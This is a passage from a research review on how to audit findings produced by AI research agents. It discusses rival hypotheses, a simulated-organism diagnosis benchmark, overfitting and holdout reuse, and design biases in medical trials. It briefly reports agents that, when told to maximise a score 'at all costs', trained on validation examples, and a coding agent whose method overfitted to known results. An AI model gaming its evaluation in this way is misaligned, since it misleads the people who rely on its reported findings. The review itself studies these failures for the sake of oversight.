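Readers usually don't know how good the search was, and Dawid and colleagues show that this weakens the argument, because a failed search is also evidence that the problem is too hard for the searchers. Suppose a reader thinks the agent's search is equally likely to catch 10% or 80% of rivals. If the search finds none, the probability that no rival exists rises from 50% to 65%, but the probability that the search catches only 10% of rivals also rises, from 50% to 61%.

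Some philosophers reject the argument altogether. *Dawid et al.’s [2015] No Alternatives Argument* (van Basshuysen, 2015) objects that it assumes what it sets out to prove, because someone who thinks only observations can support a theory has no reason to accept that a theory's probability depends on how many rivals it has. Van Basshuysen also gives a counterexample with ten equally likely hypotheses, five of which imply some background claim. Ruling out one of the five lowers the probability of the background claim from 50% to 44%. He then lowers the probability of the other four because the background claim has become less likely, and each ends up slightly below the 10% it started with.

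This counterexample doesn't work, because the fall to 44% comes only from ruling out the first hypothesis, and he counts it twice. The broader complaint is fairer. Dawid's *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* defends the starting probabilities that the argument needs as plausible in a successful research field, but automated alignment research has had little time to become one.

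Developers can partly address this by measuring *c*. They could give an agent 100 problems that each have a known rival explanation and count how many of the rivals it finds. Running more copies of the same agent probably wouldn't raise *c* much, because the copies would tend to miss the same rivals.

### Rivals that nobody has thought of

Such a count can include only known rivals. In *Exceeding our grasp*, Kyle Stanford (2006) argues that scientists have routinely failed to think of alternatives that their evidence supported equally well, and probably still do. For two centuries, nearly everything physicists counted as evidence for Newton's theory of gravity also supported general relativity, which none of them had imagined.

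Stanford accepts that ruling out alternatives works well in everyday life, where people can usually think of all the plausible ones, but he worries about relying on it for fundamental theories. Some alignment questions are more like the everyday kind. For example, a model that praises Anthropic researchers might be flattering Anthropic, AI researchers in general, or everyone, and an agent can check each possibility. An account of why models come to deceive people is closer to a fundamental theory, so failing to find an alternative should probably count as much weaker evidence that the account is right.

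### Repairing systems without understanding them

Testing whether agents that investigate rival explanations get better answers requires knowing the right answer, the rival explanations and which experiments would distinguish them. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, 2026) built 60 simulated organisms for which all of this is known. Each has 20 genes that raise or lower one another's activity, three external signals and three traits that an agent can measure. Each also has one fault, either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal that is always on.

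The agent can't see how the genes are connected. It can run up to 31 experiments, in which it raises, lowers or blocks genes, or turns on signals, and sees what happens to the traits. It then names the faulty component and says what is wrong with it. It can try to repair the organism only after this diagnosis, so it can't work backwards from a successful repair. All the names are invented, so it can't rely on remembered answers.

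Seven models each investigated all 60 organisms, a total of 420 sessions:

| Model | Average experiments | Genes tested | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.1 | 100% | 53% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.9 | 100% | 40% | 94% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 21.5 | 83% | 30% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 18.3 | 52% | 22% | 93% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17.1 | 91% | 15% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7 | 40% | 28% | 73% |
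| GPT-4o | 7.4 | 26% | 7% | 61% |

Every model was better at repair than at diagnosis. This is possible because changing a healthy gene can compensate for a faulty one. If a stuck gene overstimulates a second gene, which then distorts a trait, blocking the second gene may bring the trait back to normal. An evaluator who scored only the repairs would think that DeepSeek V3 was nearly as good as Opus, although it found the fault less than half as often. (None of these models was among the strongest available by late 2026, so the percentages may well be out of date.)

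### More experiments, same accuracy

Across the seven models in the table, those that ran more experiments on average tended to reach the correct diagnosis more often (a correlation of about 0.8), so thorough exploration appears useful.

But this pattern disappears when each model is compared only with itself. Models were right in 26% of the sessions where they ran more experiments than their own median, and in 29% of the rest. Within models, the correlation with correct diagnosis was −0.05 for the number of experiments and +0.04 for the share of genes tested. The second figure leaves out Opus and Sonnet, which tested every gene every time. So the number of experiments might help someone choose between two unfamiliar agents, since better models tend to run more of them, but it is almost no help in deciding which of one agent's reports to believe.

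Extra experiments may still be useful. An agent may keep going because an organism is confusing. Its longest sessions would then be on the hardest problems, which would hide any benefit from the extra work.

Agents could also usually get enough evidence to identify the fault. In 14 of the 60 organisms, only the true fault fitted the initial symptoms. In 39, other faults fitted too, but the available experiments could rule them out. In the other seven, at least one other fault could not be ruled out. Agents were correct about as often in the first group (31%) as in the second (30%).

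Gogleva and colleagues looked at the 43 organisms with at least one rival explanation that an experiment could exclude. Agents ran such an experiment before giving a diagnosis in 91% of sessions with these organisms, and typically ran 16 more experiments after it. Their diagnosis was correct in only 30% of those sessions.

The 91% is only slightly higher than random choice would produce. About one in five of the available experiments was discriminating, so an agent that chose ten at random would have about an 88% chance of running at least one of these. The agents chose discriminating experiments 24.1% of the time, compared with 19.2% for random choice, so they were hardly practising strong inference.

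One discriminating experiment may not be enough, either. Organisms with rivals had an average of 2.3 rivals, and in 15 of the 39 organisms with separable rivals, no single experiment could exclude them all. An agent might therefore have had evidence against one rival but not another.

A more basic problem with blaming the agents for ignoring this evidence is that it may have been ambiguous to them. Gogleva and colleagues could tell what it showed because they knew how the genes were connected and could calculate what every fault would do in every experiment. The agents had to work out the connections from the same few experiments they were trying to interpret.

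### Testing the cause in both directions

One habit did go with correct diagnoses. Some agents pushed the faulty component both up and down before deciding, while others pushed it only one way or left it alone:

| How the agent tested the true cause | Sessions | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 108 | 0% |
| In one direction | 156 | 4% |
| In both directions | 156 | 71% |

The pattern held for all seven models, with accuracy in the last group ranging from 53% for GPT-5.1 to 84% for Opus. It also makes biological sense, because if a gene is stuck at high activity, raising it further should have little effect and blocking it should have a large one, while a healthy gene may respond to both. Biologists often compare the effects of raising and lowering a gene's activity for similar reasons.

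But the causation may be reversed, as Gogleva and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that already suspects the right gene has a reason to test it again.

Suppose an agent picks a suspect early, tests it in both directions, and names it whatever the results. It picks the right suspect in 40 sessions out of 100. In the other 60 it picks a wrong one, but in 16 of those it also happens to test the true cause in both directions. So it tests the true cause both ways in 56 sessions and is right in 40 of them, or 71%, while it is never right in the remaining 44. These results look much like the real table, even though the second test never changed a diagnosis.

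Some of the gap may also come from the faulty signals. Agents could turn signals on but not off, so a session with a faulty signal could never count as testing the cause in both directions and always fell into one of the other two groups. If faulty signals were harder to diagnose, they would lower those groups' results.

Two other results suggest that testing in both directions isn't enough. A simple program called CausalSweep, which had the formula for gene activity but not the wiring, blocked and boosted every gene in turn. It predicted the results of new experiments with 93% accuracy but scored only 10% on diagnosis. The models that tested the most components in both directions also weren't the best at diagnosis. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate of two-way testing and Opus the lowest.

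A randomised experiment could separate the effect of testing a possible cause from the effect of already suspecting it. Before an agent gives its diagnosis, the researchers would pick some genes at random and show it what happens when each one goes up and down. If the agent were more accurate when the true cause was among those genes, that would show that the tests themselves help.

### Predicting what each rival implies

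To find out where the reasoning went wrong, Gogleva and colleagues took one real session for each of the 43 organisms, nearly all of them by Opus, and cut it off just before the diagnosis. They then gave all seven models the same evidence with different amounts of help:

| What the model received | Accuracy across the seven models |
|---|---|
| One decisive result, two possible faults and what each predicts | 97–100% |
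| The full record, two possible faults and what each predicts | 88–100% |
| The full record and two possible faults | 51–74% |
| The full record only | 37–77% |
| Nothing (the model's own live investigation) | 9–58% |

The models could interpret a decisive result and find it in a long record. In another version, the researchers assigned each model a hypothesis and showed it contrary evidence. The models abandoned the hypothesis at least 94% of the time, so failing to abandon a hypothesis doesn't seem to be the main problem.

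Accuracy dropped when the models had to work out for themselves what each fault would do. With two faults to choose from, DeepSeek V3 was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. The researchers saw the same drop with sessions by Qwen instead of Opus. Supplying the predictions reduces the task to matching numbers, so a drop without them is unsurprising, but its size supports the view that deriving predictions is a major weakness.

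A failure to derive predictions probably isn't the whole explanation, because it doesn't explain why Qwen did worse on the task that should have been easier. Qwen was right 53% of the time when it had to choose between the true fault and one rival, but 77% of the time when it had to name the fault unaided.

The models were also bad at recognising inconclusive results. When the two faults predicted almost the same reading, the models reported this in only 30–53% of cases, and otherwise they mostly picked the fault whose prediction was slightly closer to the reading. An agent with this habit could compare many rival explanations and still rule out the correct one because of noise.

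The last two rows of the table are the best evidence that the quality of an investigation matters. Reading another agent's record raised GPT-4o's score from 9% to 37% and Qwen's from 26% to 77%. The models were the same, so the improvement came from the record or from its tidier format. Opus scored 58% both in its live sessions and when it read the records, almost all of which were its own, so the tidier format alone probably doesn't explain the gains. The records may have revealed Opus's suspicions, because they showed which genes it had tested repeatedly. But Qwen did better than Opus, which it couldn't have done just by copying those suspicions.

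### A feature that an auditor could measure

An auditor judging a new finding can't check whether the agent tested the true cause in both directions, because the true cause isn't yet known. The auditor could check whether the agent tested the cause it *named* in both directions, but that is a different feature. The imaginary agent that always names its first suspect would pass this check in all 100 sessions and be right in 40.

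A real session shows the same problem. An agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result was closer to what the true fault predicted, though not by enough to exclude G008. After 14 more experiments, the agent named G008 as the cause. It later ran an experiment that should have given a reading of 0.79 if G008 were at fault, but the reading was 0.60. An auditor who gave credit for testing the named cause in several ways would have given this session full marks.

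A more useful measure would be the share of serious rival explanations that the agent ruled out by experiment. For each rival, the agent would have to write down beforehand what its own explanation and the rival predicted. The rival would count as ruled out only if the two predictions differed by more than the likely error and the result fit the agent's explanation better. The auditor or a separate model should add rivals that the agent left out, since otherwise the easiest way to get a high score is to list only weak ones.

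The predictions have to be correct as well as written down. An agent that misjudges what a rival explanation predicts may wrongly rule it out, and the models in the study had difficulty working out what rivals predict. The auditor could rerun some experiments in a system with a known fault and compare the agent's predictions with the results. Developers would then need to check, on tasks with known answers, that an agent's high-scoring runs are correct more often than its other runs.

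### Variety when there is a score to optimise

Trying alternatives can help more directly when the goal is something that works, because a score can be used to identify the best one even if the agent doesn't know why it is better. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) at Meta studied this in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, using about 11,000 trajectories from MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions. An agent earns a medal if its result compares well enough with those of the human entrants.

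They looked at which types of model the agent planned to train in its first few ideas, and measured the variety with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of ideas that use type *i*. Five ideas of the same type give an entropy of 0, a three–two split gives 0.97, and five different types give 2.32. Agents with higher entropy won more medals. But the results fell into two clusters, one of stronger language models and one of weaker ones, so variety could have been a sign of a better model.

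The researchers therefore changed the variety of ideas deliberately. They ran agents based on DeepSeek R1 on 22 of the competitions, ten times each, with instructions that encouraged some agents to propose different ideas and told others to propose similar ones. When agents were told to propose similar ideas, the share of tasks on which they used no more than two types of model in their first five ideas rose from 40% to 70%. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with one version of the agent software and 8.4 with another.

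This is stronger causal evidence than a correlation, but roughly half of the drop came from two competitions about converting written text into its spoken form. In those, the low-variety agents kept trying to use a model called T5 and running out of time. The other agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to try. So variety helped partly because it gave agents alternatives when they couldn't implement an idea, and this benefit may shrink as agents get better at coding. The low-variety instructions also removed a prompt to try solutions of increasing complexity, which may also have contributed to the drop. When Audran-Reiss and colleagues tried to vary the ideas by changing temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output, the medal rate didn't change.

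Evidence from research-style tasks is more mixed. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2025) had three agents improve existing methods for eight machine-learning problems, and measured how much the code varied between attempts. More variety correlated with better results on five of the eight problems, though some of these correlations were fairly weak. On two of the others, causal inference and privacy, the correlation was slightly negative. Claude Code, whose code varied least, also stopped after an average of 7% of its allotted steps, so it had far fewer chances both to vary its code and to find a good result.

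Counting ideas can also overstate their variety. *Beyond One Path* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B produced many candidate solutions but kept returning to the same underlying mechanism. Dawid and colleagues count two theories as different only if they make different predictions and solve the problem in different ways, so changing a parameter's value doesn't produce a new theory. An auditor could apply the same rule to an agent's list of hypotheses.

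### Making agents keep a register

Any measure of this kind needs a record of which rival hypotheses the agent considered and what it did about them. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) presents the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, software that makes an agent keep such a record. The agent registers each hypothesis with a prediction that follows from it and a probability that it's true. The agent can change the probability only by attaching evidence and giving its reasons. It can mark a hypothesis as supported once the probability reaches 0.8, or as refuted once it falls to 0.2, and it can't delete anything.

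They tried the protocol on questions about which crystal structures a simulation favours for different compounds, and why. In one run, the agent registered 16 hypotheses, combined several of them, and ended with a general rule it considered 97% likely. An agent without the protocol spent 83% of its recorded research steps on tests and never explicitly updated a belief. The comparison covers three runs of each kind. It isn't quite even, because the software logged belief updates automatically for one agent, while a language model identified them in the other's written reasoning.

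The agent sets the probabilities itself and also decides whether its evidence is good enough to count. Across the three research questions, it supported every hypothesis that started above 0.7. Of ten hypotheses given an 80% chance each, about two should be false. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough. Hypotheses it formed by merging earlier ones started at an average probability of 0.81, which is already above the threshold for support.

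The register makes an investigation much easier to audit, but Takahara and Mizoguchi didn't test whether it makes the conclusions more accurate. The simulated organisms would be a good way to test this. Researchers could give one group of agents the ordinary instructions, a second group the register, and a third group a register that also requires them to state what each rival predicts before every experiment. If the ordinary agents diagnosed 30% of faults, about 93 sessions in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise to 50%. There are 60 organisms, so each group would need to go through the full set twice.

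## Does testing generalisation predict that a finding will hold?

An auditor can also check whether the agent tested its finding on new data. Suppose an agent reports that a model deceives users more often in longer conversations. It may have noticed the pattern in conversations it already had, or it may have predicted the pattern and then collected new conversations to check. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over whether data supports a hypothesis more strongly when the hypothesis predicted it than when someone built the hypothesis to fit it. They call fitting a hypothesis to known data "accommodation".

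### Does it matter which came first?

The economist John Maynard Keynes thought it made no difference whether a hypothesis came before or after the data. In a 1921 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), he called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason makes the hypothesis stronger, so a mere guess gains nothing from coming first.

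An example from the philosopher Patrick Maher suggests that a hypothesis deserves more trust when it predicts results than when it is fitted to results already seen. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down 100 results in advance, ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the forecaster more about the last toss. Maher argues that this is because 99 correct forecasts are very strong evidence of a reliable method, while anyone can recite results they have seen. Marc Lange replied that the difference almost vanishes if the tosses alternate between heads and tails, because everyone can see the pattern. So a successful prediction seems to help most when people can't judge the hypothesis by looking at it.

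John Worrall argued that the important question is whether anyone needed the data to build the theory. Evidence that nobody used in this way is "use-novel". His main example is the wave theory of light, which doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light. Physicists can calculate it from the bright and dark bands that sodium light makes after passing through two slits. If light is a wave, the bands support that wavelength, but they don't support the claim that light is a wave. The theory also implies a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow. Nobody had to adjust the theory to get this result, so the spot supports the theory itself.

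A training method has adjustable settings too, such as how long to train and how to filter the data. If an agent chooses these settings by their score on a deception benchmark, a high score supports the settings, assuming the method works. On Worrall's account, a high score on a benchmark the agent did not use to choose the settings gives better support to the method itself.

### Overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain the difference by the danger of fitting a theory to the chance errors in the data as well as to the real pattern. Suppose a model's true deception rate rises by 2 percentage points with each turn of a conversation. An agent measures the rate at one to five turns, with an error of 1 point each time, and tries two ways of extending the pattern to a sixth turn:

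| Turns | True rate | Measured rate | Straight line | Curve through every measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 13% | 12.2% | 13% |
| 2 | 14% | 13% | 14.2% | 13% |
| 3 | 16% | 17% | 16.2% | 17% |
| 4 | 18% | 17% | 18.2% | 17% |
| 5 | 20% | 21% | 20.2% | 21% |
| 6 | 22% | Not measured | 22.2% | 53% |

The curve fits the five measurements perfectly, including their errors, so its prediction for the sixth turn is far off. The line's prediction is nearly right, even though it misses each measurement by about a point.

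The statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how to balance fit against simplicity. His score estimates how well a type of curve will predict new data:

log P(data, given the best-fitting curve of that type) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable quantities, which is two for the line and five for the curve. If measurement errors follow a bell curve and are typically 1 point, the curve gains 2.4 from its better fit but loses 3 for its extra quantities, so the line wins by 0.6. (Five measurements are very few, so this is only a rough guide.)

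Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor, who builds her theory from part of the data and predicts the rest, and Annie Accommodator, who uses all of it. If Penny had drawn a curve exactly through the first four measurements, it would have predicted a deception rate of 5% at five turns. The measured rate was 21%, so she would have known that something was wrong. A straight line fitted to the same four measurements predicts 19%. A successful prediction is evidence that Penny didn't overfit.

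Hitchcock and Sober's argument gives prediction no advantage in some cases. If Penny and Annie propose the same line, it will fit future data equally well, whatever data each of them had seen. It also doesn't matter who predicted what if anyone can calculate and compare the Akaike scores of their theories. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it includes no protection against overfitting. Prediction is valuable when people don't know what the theory is or how the scientist arrived at it.

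Readers of an agent's report are often in this position. The report may describe a method with two settings, but the agent may also have chosen the prompt, the data and the stopping point by looking at the same scores. Each of these choices acts like another setting. An auditor could try to count the choices from the trajectory, but testing the finding on data that couldn't have influenced any of them is usually much easier.

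### The best of 100 methods

Choosing a winner from many candidates exaggerates its quality even if nobody adjusts anything, because the winner is usually lucky as well as good. Suppose an agent compares 100 equally good methods and measures each independently with a standard error of 2 points.

The average size of this exaggeration is the standard error multiplied by the largest value one would expect among that many draws from a standard bell curve. For 100 draws the largest value averages 2.51, so the winner looks about 5 points better than it is:

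| Equally good methods compared | Exaggeration with a standard error of 2 points | Exaggeration with a standard error of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 1.6 |

More precise measurement helps a lot, but it's expensive. Cutting the standard error to a quarter takes about 16 times as much test data.

Picking the top scorer is still sensible when methods differ in quality. Suppose their true quality also varies, with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best scorer of 100 will score about 7 points above the average method, but its true quality will be only about 3.5 points higher. A developer should probably adopt it but expect half of its lead to disappear.

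Testing the winner once on fresh data gives an estimate that is right on average. If the developer instead tests five finalists on the fresh data and quotes the best result, some of the exaggeration comes back. With five equally good finalists and the same standard error, the exaggeration would be about 2.3 points.

### How a test set wears out

A held-out test is fair only while the finding doesn't depend on the test data. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, explains that this independence ends as soon as a researcher changes a model after seeing its score. In machine-learning competitions, teams submit many versions and see each one's score, so a team can keep climbing the leaderboard without improving its model.

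The damage can be greater than that from choosing the best of many scores. Suppose an agent that knows nothing about the subject submits 100 sheets of random answers to a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Most sheets score about 50%, and the luckiest scores about 54%. The agent then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50% and combines them by majority vote with those that scored above 50%. The combined sheet will score about 60%. With 400 random sheets it would score about 69%, although the agent would still get only half of any new questions right.

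*Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, explains that if a researcher fixes all the questions in advance, the amount of data needed to answer them all accurately grows with the logarithm of their number. Going from 100 questions to 10,000 roughly doubles it. If each question can depend on earlier answers, and the researcher sees exact averages, the amount may have to grow in proportion to the number of questions, so the same increase would require 100 times as much data.

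*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes their solution in full, which is to reveal less about the held-out data. A researcher can do anything with the training data but can consult the held-out data only through a program called Thresholdout. If a result is about the same on both sets, the program confirms this without giving a number. If the results differ, it returns an estimate with random noise added. The researcher can then ask an enormous number of questions of the held-out set, provided they don't overfit too often. The number of times they can overfit grows roughly with the square of the number of held-out examples.

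This guarantee covers new data of the same kind. A developer can't learn from Thresholdout whether a method will work on a different model, however carefully they use it.

In practice, reusing test sets has done less harm than the theory allows. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, review studies of human researchers who had reused the same benchmarks for years. When one team built new test sets for two famous image-recognition benchmarks, models scored lower on them, but improvements on the old tests mostly carried over. Another team found little serious overfitting in more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle.

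### Gaps between development and test scores

Research agents can make many more attempts than people, so they might overfit to their tests faster. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) studied this on 22 competitions from MLE-bench. The agents guided their work with a validation score, calculated on training data they had set aside. A separate test set decided whether they won a medal.

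Over 24 hours, the real medal rate of one agent, AIDE, levelled off and even fell slightly, while the rate estimated from its validation scores kept rising. The agents had often produced better solutions than the ones they submitted. Picking each final solution by its test score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, a large gain given that the best agent won medals in 47.7% of attempts. This probably overstates what better judgement could achieve, because the best of many test scores is also partly due to luck.

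Toledo and colleagues called the problem overfitting. An overlapping team at Meta later suspected instead that the agents' validation scores were unreliable (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, *AIRA2*, March 2026). Agents split the data in their own ways, so one solution could beat another because it had an easier split. Bugs also inflated some scores, and one bug gave a perfect score whatever the data.

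They therefore took evaluation away from the agents. A separate program scored every solution on the same hidden data, and a further hidden set decided which solution to submit. They measured success by percentile rank, which is an agent's position among the human competitors:

| Who evaluates the solutions | Rank after 24 hours | Rank after 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The agents | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| A separate program, on fixed hidden data | 71.8 | 76.0 |

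(The paper's text gives slightly smaller gains than this comparison, 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72.)

The new procedure changed several things at once, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped most. But choosing the final solution using the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it using unused data. If the agents had been memorising quirks of the search data, the unused data should have worked clearly better. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation caused most of the earlier decline, though they expect real overfitting may still appear when agents have more computing power.

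Bertran and colleagues also found little overfitting when agents saw only their scores. Claude agents worked on eight datasets for up to several hundred rounds each, and their validation and held-out results stayed close throughout. The agents did about as well when the only feedback was whether a new model had beaten the previous best. This suggests they weren't relying on tiny differences between scores, where chance has the most influence.

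The gap can be far worse when the score is based on little data. *cua-speedrun* (2026) describes a coding agent that had to estimate a model's result on 107 computer tasks from only 32 of them. The agent developed its approach using results from six models, and over 34 attempts its average error on those models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which it never saw, the error went from 3.90 to 4.00. One model is too few to measure the true error precisely, but the apparent improvement clearly didn't carry over. There are more than 10²⁷ ways to choose 32 tasks from 107, so many of them will match six known results almost perfectly by chance.

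These results are consistent. With 5,000 test questions and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about 0.4 points, so the best of 100 equally good models would look only about 1 point better than it is. Alignment researchers often have thousands of test questions but only a few models. An agent's claim about how a method affects performance on those questions may therefore be reliable even if its claim about models in general is overfitted to the few it tested.

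### Passing on a finding in a few words

Bertran and colleagues also tested whether a finding can be recreated from a very short description. One agent develops a method, and another summarises it in as few as 32 tokens. A fresh agent then has to recreate the result from the summary and the training data, without seeing the validation data or the original code. The summary should be enough if the method works because of a general idea, but it is too short to hold the details of the validation data that an overfitted method would rely on. The fresh agents came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases.

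To see what happens when agents do overfit, the researchers gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score "at all costs". Some agents trained on those examples. The score improved at 102 points, and at 38 of them the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. Fresh agents given 128-token summaries reproduced none of these 38 results, and also failed to reproduce six of the other 64.

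This check can be run on an agent's finding without a new test set. But the overfitting in this experiment was blatant, and subtler cases might pass. False alarms would also be more of a problem in ordinary work. If only five of 100 findings were overfitted, the check would flag those five and about nine sound ones. Some good findings may also be too complicated to summarise so briefly.

### Interpretability claims on new inputs

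Claims about a model's internal parts are easy to overfit because they often rest on a few examples or on an average. Testing on just ten new texts would have exposed the doubtful "previous-token" label in Pythia-160M. The label fit only 42% of texts, so the chance of it fitting at least nine of the ten was about one in 400.

A claim such as "this head copies names" should come with a description of where it is meant to apply, and the new texts used to test it should cover that whole range. Ten more sentences about Mary giving John a drink would provide little evidence of what the head does in computer code or in French. Haklay and colleagues checked only a small number of components, so their results don't show how often published labels fail in general.

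### Testing by the evaluator and testing by the agent

So far, the strongest evidence has come from tests that an evaluator imposed. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes one such test, given to two coding agents working on recordings of Quran recitation. In an initial study, the score couldn't distinguish a better algorithm from one that had memorised more of the answers. The experimenters then set aside 40% of the recordings, stopped showing the agents the expected answers, and told them that memorising would not help. The experimenters themselves scored the final programs on the hidden recordings.

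A test like this is a stricter check of the conclusion, and an agent can pass it without having considered whether its method generalises. An agent's own decision to try a finding on other prompts, datasets or models is a feature of its process. An auditor would want to know whether that decision provides any further evidence about a finding that has already passed the evaluator's test.

Testing generalisation might predict that a finding will hold. An evaluator can test only some of the ways conditions may change. The best method in Anthropic's weak-teacher project, for instance, carried over much better to maths than to code. An agent that looked for such limits may have fixed the problem or narrowed its claim. And if an agent often predicts correctly where its methods will fail, its record is evidence that its approach is reliable, much like the forecaster's 99 correct tosses.

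There is little direct evidence. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports an attempt to make agents more careful by giving them strict validation rules, to reduce the gap between the solution an agent picks and the one that does best on the test. There were too few results to draw a strong conclusion. Zou and colleagues compared 12 measures of how agents work, using a newer version of their benchmark with 18 tasks and six agents. Two of the measures, settling on an approach early and exploring in a focused direction, were associated with better final results, but neither is a test of generalisation. Varied solutions and heavier use of computing power were not associated with better results.

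The *AIRA2* results are a reason for caution. The agents were already checking their work on data they had set aside, but they did so inconsistently, and a fixed external check worked much better. An auditor would have learned almost nothing from recording only that each agent had validated its solution.

None of these studies compares findings the agent had tested further with findings it hadn't, where both had passed the same held-out test. Researchers could do this by trying both groups on a model that neither the agents nor the evaluator had used. If 80% of the further-tested findings held up and 60% of the others did, about 80 findings in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. As with the simulated organisms, researchers should compare runs of the same agent. To learn whether the extra testing itself helps, they would have to require it in a random half of the runs.

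Until someone does this, an auditor should give more weight to the results of an agent's tests than to the fact that it ran them. Success on a second model is further evidence for a method, and anyone can repeat the test. What the agent did after a failure also matters. If the method fails on the second model and the agent revises it until it passes, that model has become part of the development data, and the finding needs to be tested on a third.

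## How did medicine and psychology learn which study features predict reliable results?

Medical researchers have been making this kind of comparison since the 1990s. They had long learned from textbooks to design trials in certain ways, mostly because of what might go wrong otherwise. In meta-epidemiology, they test this advice by collecting many trials of the same treatments, sorting them by whether they have a particular feature, and comparing the results.

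### Comparing trials of the same treatment

The treatments have to match because some study features are more common with certain treatments. A drug company can give half the patients a dummy pill, but a surgeon can rarely hide whether an operation took place. If operations happen to help more than drugs, someone comparing all trials would wrongly attribute the larger effects to a lack of blinding (keeping people unaware of who got which treatment). *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) therefore reviewed only studies that compared trials within the same clinical question. Most of these studies use meta-analyses, each pooling trials of one treatment for one condition. They estimate the difference in effect between trials with and without a feature inside each meta-analysis, then average the differences.

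Suppose half of untreated patients have a bad outcome, so the odds of one are 50 to 50, or 1. A treatment that lowers the share to 40% lowers the odds to 40 to 60, or 0.67, which gives an odds ratio of 0.67. Researchers then calculate:

ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio in trials without the feature / odds ratio in trials with it

A result below 1 means that trials without the feature report more benefit.

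*Empirical evidence of bias* (Schulz, Chalmers and colleagues, 1995) examined how the design of 250 trials, from 33 meta-analyses on pregnancy and childbirth, was related to their results. In some trials allocation was concealed, which means that the person enrolling patients couldn't find out which treatment the next patient would get. A doctor who can find out may steer sicker patients away from the new treatment, even if the list of assignments is random. Trials with inadequate concealment made treatments look more effective, with odds ratios 41% lower on average than in trials with adequate concealment. If 50 in 100 untreated patients had a bad outcome, a treatment that really spared 10 of them would seem to spare 22. Trials that weren't double-blind exaggerated odds ratios by 17%.

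Later estimates for concealment were much smaller. *Influence of reported study design characteristics on intervention effect estimates* (Savović and colleagues, 2012) combined seven such studies, including the one by Schulz and colleagues, covering 1,973 trials in 234 meta-analyses. It found bias mainly for subjective outcomes and little sign of it for objective ones such as death. This makes sense, since hope can influence a judgement about whether a wound has healed but not about whether the patient is alive.

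The MetaBLIND study by Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, covered 1,153 trials and found no clear average effect of blinding at all:

| Study | Ratio without adequate concealment | Ratio without double-blinding |
|---|---|---|
| Schulz and colleagues | 0.59 (0.70 if the report was unclear) | 0.83 |
| Savović and colleagues | 0.93 | 0.87 |
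| Moustgaard and colleagues | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The first estimate of how much poor concealment distorts results came from one branch of medicine, and a striking early result is often partly luck. If reviewers had only Schulz and colleagues' figure, they would have discounted trials with poor concealment far too heavily. With a ratio of 0.93, the treatment that spares 10 patients in 100 would seem to spare about 12.

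### Does blinding matter?

The results surprised Moustgaard and colleagues, who had analyzed blinding separately for patients, healthcare providers and outcome assessors, groups that earlier studies had often combined. For assessors judging subjective outcomes, the ratio was 1.01, with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 1.18. For patients reporting their own outcomes, it was 0.91, but the interval ran from 0.61 to 1.34, so a large bias was still possible.

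*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) had already reached a different answer by comparing blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trials. It covered 21 trials in which both had judged the same outcome, mostly in the same patients. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. They recorded 35% fewer treatment failures than the blinded assessors among patients who got the new treatment, but only 18% fewer in the control groups.

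This design gives stronger evidence about cause because the patients and treatment are the same and little differs except what the assessor knows. By contrast, trials that use blinding differ from other trials in many ways. In the MetaBLIND data, the odds of adequate concealment were three times as high when the assessors were blinded. Moustgaard and colleagues would expect this sort of clustering to make blinding look more important than it is, but other differences could hide its effect. For example, trials that imitate everyday practice may skip blinding and also find smaller benefits because patients don't always follow the treatment.

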